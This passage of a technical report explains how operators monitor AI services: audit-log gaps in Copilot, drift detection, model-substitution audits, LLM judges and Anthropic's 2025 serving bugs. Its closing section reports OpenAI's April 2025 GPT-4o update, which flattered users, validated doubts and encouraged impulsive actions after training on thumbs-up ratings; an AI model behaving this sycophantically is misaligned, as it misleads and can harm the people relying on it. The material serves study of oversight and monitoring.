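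When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally listed the file, but it did not if the user asked Copilot to leave the link to the file out of the summary. With no special skill, an employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving a trace in the log. Korman found the gap by accident while trying to create log entries to test a product. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the problem a year earlier.

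Microsoft searched over 90 million entries in its own logs and found no confirmed exploitation, which is reassuring but not conclusive. A log can show that an employee opened a file through Copilot, but judging whether the employee meant to steal it may require facts that only the employer has. The search could also cover only the period for which Microsoft had logs, and Microsoft gives no dates in its account. If the gap was open for a year, an operator that kept such logs for 90 days could have checked only about a quarter of that time.

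Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether to tell customers. According to Korman, Microsoft classed the problem as "important" rather than "critical" and planned no public notice, because it would install the fix automatically and customers had nothing to do. He replied that companies use audit logs in lawsuits and to meet legal duties, so they needed to know their logs might be incomplete. Korman has the better argument, because the fix only corrected the logging of Copilot's future activity. A company investigating a leak from the spring of 2025 could still have mistaken a missing entry for proof that nobody had opened the file. Microsoft described the case in its 2026 report, about a year after Korman reported the problem.

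### The privacy objection

Collecting this information also creates a security risk. People enter medical details, legal problems and trade secrets into AI applications, and a shared platform gathers such text from thousands of companies. If the platform with 10 million requests a day stored all of them for 30 days, an intruder could steal 300 million requests. Storing them for only seven days would reduce that number to 70 million. If the platform stored no text, an intruder would have to intercept requests as they arrived.

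Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues against putting prompts in a general audit log because administrators could read private conversations, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect them all. Splunk sells software for analysing logs, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of logging.

Limits on staff access reduce the danger. At Microsoft, the security staff who manage audit records for its online services have no permanent administrative access to the main log stores. They have to request temporary approval each time. Anthropic also limits when its engineers can read conversations. Some companies use software that summarises many conversations together, so that staff see patterns instead of individual messages. All these measures make investigations slower or less precise, and they do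 little for a customer who objects to the operator having the text at all.

The objection is strongest against storing full conversations by default, and much weaker against recording the model version, server pool or filter version, which are facts about the platform. Other fields look harmless but may not be. A data source named "cancer-treatment" reveals something about the person whose question led the system to use it, and a conversation identifier can connect that question to others. The operator should restrict access to these fields as well, even though they contain none of the user's words.

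Some logs also protect privacy. A hospital uses its audit log to find out whether a member of staff has opened a neighbour's medical file. The log has to record who opened the file, the file's name and the time, but it doesn't need to include what the person typed. Copilot's log had a gap where the file's name should have been, so customers lost a safeguard for confidential information without gaining any privacy.

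## Detecting faults in the model service, from outages to silent quality drift

An outage is easy to detect, because requests fail and customers complain within minutes. Silent quality drift is much harder to detect. Output quality falls, suddenly or gradually, while the service reports no error. A model that usually gets 90 per cent of answers right still gets about one in ten wrong on a normal day, so a few bad replies are little evidence of drift. The operator has to find out whether the error rate has risen.

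### Signals that need no judgement of quality

The cheapest signals are numbers that a program can collect without deciding whether a reply is right.

| Signal | What a sudden change may indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Crashed or overloaded servers, expired keys | Whether replies with a success code are true |
| Latency (time to respond) | Overload, slower hardware, longer replies | Whether a fast reply is correct |
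| Output length | A new model version, edited instructions, replies that stop too early | Whether shorter replies are worse |
| Refusals | A more cautious model, a stricter filter, a wave of misuse | Whether the refused requests were legitimate |
| Malformed output | A change that breaks the format of tool calls | Whether well-formed values are right |
| Unexpected characters | A fault in how the servers choose or decode tokens | Whether the ordinary words are right |
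| Cache misses | Edited instructions, or routing that moves conversations between machines | Whether the replies changed at all |
| Cost | Loops, retries, longer prompts | Whether the extra work improved the answers |

A platform can save its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it for later requests that start with the same text. A cache miss is a request for which the platform has to do that work again. If a programmer at the kitchenware shop adds the current time to the top of the assistant's instructions, nearly every request becomes a cache miss and costs more, even if the replies are just as good.

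Averages can hide a fault. If 1 per cent of requests take 60 seconds and the rest take one second, the average is only 1.6 seconds. An operator that also tracks the slowest 1 per cent of requests will notice the problem.

Even a rise in the refusal rate from 2 to 2.1 per cent is easy to detect across all the platform's traffic. But someone has to read some of the refused requests to find out whether the model has begun to reject ordinary refund questions or is correctly rejecting a wave of fake bank messages.

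All these numbers can stay normal while the model's behaviour changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an endpoint (an address where a provider serves a particular model) can pass the usual health checks while its formatting, tone or use of tools drifts enough to break a customer's software.

### Four causes of silent quality drift

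A fall in quality can come from the model, the way the platform serves it, the prompt and settings, or what customers ask. Engineers need to know the cause, because rolling back the model will not help if a programmer at the shop has deleted a line from the prompt.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | The platform moves the name "model-a" to a new version | The version field changes, and test scores change on all machines |
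| Serving fault | New serving software swaps digits in long numbers | The model version is the same, but scores fall after a software release or only on some machines |
| Changed prompt or setting | A programmer shortens the assistant's instructions | Scores fall when test questions go through the application, but not when they go straight to the model |
| Changed inputs | Customers ask more about returns after Christmas | Scores on fixed questions hold steady while the average for real traffic falls |

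A change in inputs can look like a worse model. Suppose the shop's assistant correctly answers 95 per cent of questions about delivery, 80 per cent of those about returns and 90 per cent of those about products. In December, delivery makes up half of all questions, returns 30 per cent and products 20 per cent, so the assistant gets 89.5 per cent right overall. In January, delivery falls to 35 per cent and returns rise to 45 per cent. The overall score drops to 87.3 per cent, although the assistant is as good at each topic as before. The shop can check this by weighting January's topic scores by December's shares, which brings the result back to 89.5 per cent.

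Providers sometimes change system prompts as well. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on X were served a version with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

Customers usually cannot see the operator's records, so they may notice a change without knowing its cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can point that name at a new version, so a changed model is a plausible explanation, but the test alone does not prove it.

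The timing of a change can help explain its cause. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked chatbots the same political questions every day. For most of the chatbots, scores of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores given one day apart. For Mistral, the difference rose from 0.67 points at one day to about 1.0 at 25 days, mostly because its system changed once in the middle of the month. A jump like this suggests a release or a new setting. Slow drift is harder to explain, especially since the chatbots could search the web and may have been responding to the news.

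### Changed behaviour and lost ability

An early study of drift, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), started a debate about what a lower score means. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Both models got worse at some tasks and better at others. GPT-4 had become less likely to follow users' instructions, which seemed to be a main reason its scores changed, while GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change in instruction following.

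Critics objected that a model can behave differently without having lost any ability. Suppose a test runs the model's answer as a computer program. If a new version writes the same program but adds a friendly sentence before it, every answer fails, although the model is as good at programming as before. A tester can check for this by removing the sentence and running the program again, or by asking the model more firmly to return only code. If the score recovers, the ability is still there.

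The critics were right about ability, but a customer's software that expects bare code stops working whether the model has lost ability or only changed its behaviour. The distinction matters more for the repair, because changed behaviour may need only a new instruction or a more tolerant program, while a loss of ability requires the old model or a better one.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often a version's answers changed when they repeated the questions, and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. A change must exceed this background variation to count as drift, yet *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that none of the earlier drift studies it reviewed reported the smallest change their methods could detect.

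### Fixed test prompts on production servers

An operator can separate changes in the model service from changes in customers' questions by asking the same questions again and again. This requires ground truth, a trusted record of the right answers. The test then has four steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the settings and the method of grading.
2. Send the prompts to the production servers by the same route as customers' requests, with enough prompts for each server pool.
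3. Store each grade with the time, model version, serving software and server pool.
4. Compare the scores with those from a period when the service was known to work well.

The second step is important because a separate test machine may have different hardware or software and is usually less busy. Production servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the model's output, even when the customer has set randomness to zero.

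The number of answers needed depends mainly on how small a fall the operator wants to detect. For a comparison of two groups, a standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of answers in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after. The 1.96 stands for 5 per cent significance, which means that the test raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 stands for 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

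For a fall from 90 to 87 per cent, the formula gives about 1,800 answers per group. The shop's nightly test has only 200 questions, so comparing one night with another would detect such a fall only about 15 per cent of the time. The comparison would have 80 per cent power only for a fall of about ten points.

Asking the same questions before and after helps because differences in their difficulty cancel out. If 6.5 per cent of answers change from right to wrong and 3.5 per cent from wrong to right, the net fall is again three points. Detecting that fall with a paired test takes about 870 questions, each asked once before and once after.

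Rare faults are much harder to detect. Suppose a fault affects 0.8 per cent of traffic, as a routing fault at Anthropic did at first in 2025, and lowers the share of correct answers to those requests from 90 to 80 per cent. The average over all traffic falls by only 0.08 points, from 90 to 89.92 per cent. The operator would need about 2.2 million graded answers per group to detect that drop, but only about 200 per group if it compared the affected server pool with a healthy one.

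| Comparison | Correct before | Correct after | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, moderate fault | 90% | 87% | About 1,800 |
| All traffic, fault in 0.8% of requests | 90% | 89.92% | About 2.2 million |
| Affected server pool only | 90% | 80% | About 200 |

If a nightly test sent 1,800 questions at random, only about 14 would reach the affected machines, so the operator should spread the test prompts across all pools.

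Cost limits how often anyone can run such tests. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, an independent project that tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day, and its maker stopped after 40 days. A platform operator could easily afford that, but a volunteer checking other companies' services might not.

### Canary releases

In a canary release, the operator tries a new version on a small share of traffic before releasing it to everyone. It might send a random 1 per cent of conversations to the new version and the rest to the old one. Both groups then contain the same kinds of questions from the same days, so a difference between them cannot be due to a change in what customers ask. The operator should assign whole conversations, because the outcome of a conversation that switches between versions is hard to attribute to either.

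A canary release on the platform with 10 million daily requests would receive 100,000 requests a day. That is plenty to compare 1,800 answers per group, but people would need 120 hours to grade the 3,600 answers at two minutes each.

Automatic checks are much cheaper, though they may need a longer trial. The earlier fault raised the share of badly formatted replies from 10 to 11 in 10,000. In one day the canary would produce about 110 such replies instead of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fault, the operator would have to run the canary for about eight days. If the operator normally expands a release after one day, most faults of this size will reach everyone.

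Some faults also appear only after the canary has ended. A new version may work well on lightly loaded machines and fail when it receives all the traffic. And a canary tests only the operator's deliberate changes, so it does not detect a hardware fault that develops when no change is being rolled out.

### Shifts in customers' questions

To find out whether inputs have changed, an analyst can sort them into groups, by topic, length or language, and compare the share of each group over time. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

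$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where *e*ᵢ is the share of group *i* in the earlier period and *a*ᵢ its share now. For the shop's move from delivery questions to returns:

| Topic | December | January | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 50% | 35% | 0.053 |
| Returns | 30% | 45% | 0.061 |
| Products | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.114 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means large change. The shop's result would count as moderate. These limits are only conventions and don't account for sample size. With ten groups and 200 questions in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, so a small shop could reach 0.1 quite often with no real change.

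PSI also covers only the groups that somebody has chosen. If many customers began writing in Polish about the same topics as before, the shares by topic would not change, and only a count by language would reveal the shift. A high PSI does not mean that the answers got worse, because the assistant might be excellent at answering questions about returns. The analyst should therefore use PSI to decide which questions to examine, and then grade a sample from the groups that grew.

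### Tests of whether two services produce the same outputs

A customer who has no list of right answers can still test whether a service behaves like a trusted copy of the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. In their simulations, they took 25 prompts, collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each source, and compared the replies position by position. The measure of difference is

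$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where the first term is the average number of matching positions between two replies from the trusted copy, the second is the same for the service, and the last compares one reply from each. Suppose that replies are 50 tokens long, that two replies from the same source match in 20 positions on average, and that replies from different sources match in 17. Then *D* is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6.

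Chance might also produce a difference of 6. To estimate how likely that is, a program can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of these random splits give 6 or more, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance) is about 1 per cent.

The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or quantised (stored with less precise weights to save memory). It was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation. They then applied it to 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says Together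 did not see the results before publication.

Gao and colleagues' result shows that many customers were not getting exactly the model they expected, but it does not show that 11 endpoints gave poor answers, because a different output is not always worse. On a set of programming tasks, the measured difference between two services explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how far their accuracy differed.

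Honest providers can fail such tests too, because they choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, often without publishing them. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this by comparing a service with many legitimate set-ups instead of one. It assumes that a changed setting makes all the replies slightly more or less probable under the claimed model, while a substitute model produces a few very improbable replies. The program first adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations less probable than expected.

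In the study, 10 per cent of replies came from a cheaper model, and each audit used 200 requests. The method detected the main substitute in 33 to 100 per cent of audits, depending on the model and the type of request. Its false alarm rate was no more than 6.9 per cent on any of the 26 endpoints with no substitution. In one case it detected no substitutions at all; the substitute was the previous version of the same model, on its developer's own platform.

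Older tests did worse in this comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had reported better power than earlier methods when a provider replaced a model in only part of its traffic. But once TokenRhythm's researchers set the alarm threshold high enough for honest providers to pass, that test and an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test both had zero power against 10 per cent substitution. TokenRhythm's researchers adapted the competing methods themselves, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison. Still, TokenRhythm is right that a test that raises an alarm at every unusual setting is of little use for accusing a provider of substitution.

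API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so customers cannot use it on closed models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models make different but repeatable mistakes. This method detected all 155 substitutions tested on 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 controls. In simulations where a provider substituted another model for only 15 per cent of requests, it detected 95 per cent of cases. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms as inconsistent with their references. An audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the initial work of recording a reference.

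Passing an audit proves less than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify that a provider serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. For example, a test made of short questions would miss a serving fault that affects only very long documents.

### Cheaper tests that can run every hour

These audits compare a service with a reference, but a customer can also compare it with its own past behavior. Chauvin and colleagues did this in a 2025 study using log probabilities. A model computes a probability for each candidate next token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and tested whether the average log probabilities had changed.

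The researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Running their log-probability test hourly would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The log-probability test was also better at detecting small changes in experiments on models that the researchers had altered themselves.

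However, the 37 cases are only suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

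About two months later, most of the same team removed that last limitation in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). They look for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to begin its response with either of two tokens. At the lowest temperature setting, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, often even after a small change to the model. A nearly tied prompt is much more sensitive to such changes. Suppose a prompt produces "Yes" and "No" equally often, and after an update it produces "Yes" ten times in a row. If the model hadn't changed, the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000.

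The researchers find such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services they tested. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it costs about one-thirtieth as much as comparable tests. An operator could run a test like this on each server pool all day and use the more expensive graded questions only when a probability shifts. Engineers could use the shift to decide where to look, but it would not show whether customers were getting worse answers.

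### Model judges and their errors

Real traffic usually has no list of right answers. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that reliable labels are often late, expensive or unavailable after release. Many companies therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The shop might give a judge each conversation, along with the shop's returns policy and a list of criteria, and ask whether the reply was acceptable.

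Judges make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. To measure both, people have to grade a set of replies that the judge has also graded. If *f* is the true failure rate, the share that the judge flags is

$$\text{flagged} = \text{sensitivity} \times f + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - f)$$

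*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses an equation of this kind to derive a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For failure rates, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), the correction is

$$f = \frac{\text{flagged} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} - (1 - \text{specificity})}$$

Suppose the judge flags 8 per cent of replies and has 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The true failure rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent. Of 1,000 replies, 40 would be failures. The judge would flag 32 of them, along with 48 of the 960 good replies, so its precision, the share of flags that are real failures, would be 40 per cent.

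The correction is very sensitive to errors in specificity. If the judge passed 92 per cent of good replies instead of 95, false flags alone would account for the whole 8 per cent and the estimate would be zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With 10,000 judged replies and a human-graded set of 100 failures and 100 good replies, the 95 per cent confidence interval in this example runs from zero to nearly 10 per cent. Increasing the good replies in the human-graded set to 1,000 narrows it to about 2 to 6 per cent, so when failures are rare, people should spend most of their grading time on good replies.

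A poor judge makes this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both were 55 per cent, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would change the estimated failure rate by ten points, compared with 1.3 points in the shop's example.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new replies as on the human-graded ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1 per cent and a specificity of 96.8 per cent, but the human-graded set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments. The paper acknowledges that it had to assume the same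 error rates for those pairs.

In monitoring, the assumption is most likely to fail when a new kind of fault appears. A judge might catch 80 per cent of rude or irrelevant replies but none that swap digits in an order number, because it has no access to the customer's real one. The share of replies flagged would not change, so the corrected estimate would stay at 4 per cent despite the new fault. The judge can also drift if its provider updates it. The shop should keep the judge on one version and regularly rerun it on the same human-graded replies.

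Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested the judge in their company's food-ordering agent. A program generated the customers' side of the conversations, and people reviewed the full transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic system had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the check that could block a faulty version had flagged no conversations.

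The judge had written notes about many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in order confirmation or the shopping cart, but the judge could only score intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The blocking check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

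No formula can correct for a check that never flags anything, because its result is the same whether 1 per cent or 30 per cent of conversations are faulty. The study covers a single product and small numbers (the confidence interval for two out of nine runs is 6 to 55 per cent), so its figure of 22 per cent is a poor guide to how other judges perform. Still, any company can copy its test with little effort by putting some known defects into the system and checking that an alarm reaches a person.

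### Repeated tests and the cumulative sum

A test at the 5 per cent significance level raises a false alarm one time in 20. If the shop runs one every night, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year, with a 51 per cent chance of at least one within two weeks. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may well ignore the next real one.

The same thing happens when an operator runs many tests at once. An operator that tests 125 server pools at 5 per cent each should expect about six false alarms per round. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by 125. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent in one pool then takes about 480 answers per group instead of 200. Testing all 125 pools takes 60,000 answers per group, far fewer than the 2.2 million per group needed for the pooled comparison.

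Stricter thresholds make each test less sensitive, so it helps to combine evidence from several nights. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far results are worse than expected:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here *x*ₜ is tonight's number of wrong answers, *μ* the usual number, and *k* an allowance for chance variation, often half the rise the operator wants to detect. The total cannot go below zero, so a long run of good nights does not hide a later fault. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit *h*.

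In the shop's nightly test of 200 questions, the assistant usually gets 20 wrong. A fall from 90 to 87 per cent correct would raise that to 26, so *k* is 3, and the shop adds each night's excess over 23. It sets *h* at 18. The first six nights after a fault might look like this:

| Night | Wrong answers | Excess over 23 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 10 |
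| 4 | 27 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 24 | 1 | 15 |
| 6 | 28 | 5 | 20 (alarm) |

None of these nights would be significant alone, because a single night would need 29 wrong answers. With these settings, the shop should get roughly one false alarm every three years and detect a fall to 87 per cent after about seven nights on average. If the shop checked each night separately and kept false alarms about as rare, it would need 35 wrong answers in one night to raise an alarm, and would take about 24 nights to detect the same fall. These figures assume that each night's errors are independent. If the same hard questions go wrong every night, the shop should estimate the normal variation from its own past scores.

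Chauvin and colleagues (2025) mention CUSUM as an option for tracking log probabilities but do not test it. Leshin and colleagues use a related method in their Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. It adds up the evidence with e-values, statistics designed to let an operator check the results after every test without increasing false alarms.

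In controlled trials, the monitor detected a change of model family, model version, serving software or quantisation at the next check. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks and 14,400 requests. That would take 18 hours with hourly checks, or three days with a check every four hours. The monitor's developers ran these trials themselves. They report only one confirmation from a live service, in December 2025, when the provider Parasail said it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

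Some services vary too much for such a test to work well. In November 2025, nearly every check of one model on the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model on its developer's own service showed no change. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that constant variation between machines can make it hard to distinguish a change in a service from ongoing slight instability. If every check triggers an alarm, customers cannot use the alarms to identify when a new fault begins.

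A baseline that moves every day can hide a slow decline. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 test compares each day with the day before, which suits sudden changes. If quality fell by a tenth of a point every day, each day would look almost the same as the last, but after two months the service would be six points worse. The shop should therefore also keep a set of scores from a period when people checked the answers, and compare every later month with it.

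## Three quality failures that the providers' checks missed

Between April 2025 and April 2026, users noticed three drops in quality that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests had missed. One came from a newly trained model, another from faults in the serving software, and the third from changes to an application's settings, code and instructions. In each case the service kept answering requests, and the company later published a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

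### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and offers them through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs on these systems.

The routing bug began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up separate servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens at once. Some shorter requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. This first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the platform spreads its load accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went there.

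Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. Suppose that 100 customers send 50 messages each, and that 40 of these 5,000 messages (0.8 per cent) go to the wrong server. If the platform routed every message independently, about 33 customers would get a poor reply, and most of them would get only one. With sticky routing, a single customer could get nearly all 40 while the others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 per cent, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent.

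The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to the TPU servers behind its own API. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

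The third was a fault in how the software selected tokens. To produce the next token, the software finds the most probable candidates and picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. Sorting all the candidates across many chips is slow, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which should make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens. But a bug in the compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results, which could leave out even the most probable token.

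Suppose the kitchenware shop's assistant is about to tell a customer how many days she has to return a kettle. The model gives "30" a probability of 90 per cent, "60" 6 per cent and "14" 4 per cent. If the software drops "30", it will choose "60" in 60 per cent of replies and "14" in the rest. Every answer will be wrong, although the model has not changed.

An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token because different steps used number formats of different precision. Probabilities of 0.4510 and 0.4515, for example, round to the same value in the shorter format but differ in the longer one, so two steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. On 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates), they deployed code that fixed this mismatch and removed the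 workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. Without it, the fault in the shortcut began to affect replies.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had enabled debugging tools.

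### Why Anthropic's checks did not reveal them

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand, and the change goes first to a small canary group. The company says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if the model writes code with a syntax error, it may read the error message and fix it. A benchmark that grades only the finished program would count that as a success, but the user has to wait for the extra attempt.

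Anthropic does not explain why the canary groups failed to reveal the bugs, but the routing bug may have affected too few requests to be noticed. In a canary of 100,000 requests, 800 would go to the wrong servers. If this lowered the share of correct answers to those requests from 90 to 80 per cent, it would add 80 wrong answers to the usual 10,000, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 95. The compiler bug depended on batch size, so a lightly loaded canary might not have triggered it.

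Anthropic also limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the replies they needed to reproduce a bug. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day.

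| Bug | Start | Main repairs | Days from start to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September | 30 to the first fix, 44 to the last |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus models by 28 August, Sonnet 4 on 2 September | 3 and 8 |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September | About 9 and 17 |

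The two repair dates for corrupted output suggest that engineers treated the symptom on one model before they understood its cause. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted a status notice from Anthropic. The notice blamed Anthropic's serving software for 56.5 hours of poorer replies from Opus 4.1 and announced a rollback. Its dates and models match those of the corrupted-output bug, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

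Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, explained the routing bug to customers on 9 September, 35 days after the bug began. The company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes two outside criticisms. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks that a piece of code gives a known correct result. The criticism is reasonable for the token selection code, because a program can calculate the correct candidates exactly, but a test with only one batch size could still have passed despite the bug. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running on three kinds of hardware was worth the effect on development speed and customers. But the variety also protected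 some customers, since the corrupted output and the compiler bug never reached Bedrock or Vertex AI.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

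The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's second and more detailed account, says that the company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

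Suppose someone asks about a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher total, 0.82 to 0.66, if the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, but the flattering one leads by 0.75 to 0.70 if the two signals have equal weight. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened its main signal in a similar way, and that this signal had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect.

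OpenAI's checks before the launch gave conflicting results.

| Check | What it indicated | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, which compares two versions on real users | The small group who tried the update seemed to like it | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |
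| Expert testers, who talk to the model before launch | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | They were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company decided to launch because of positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

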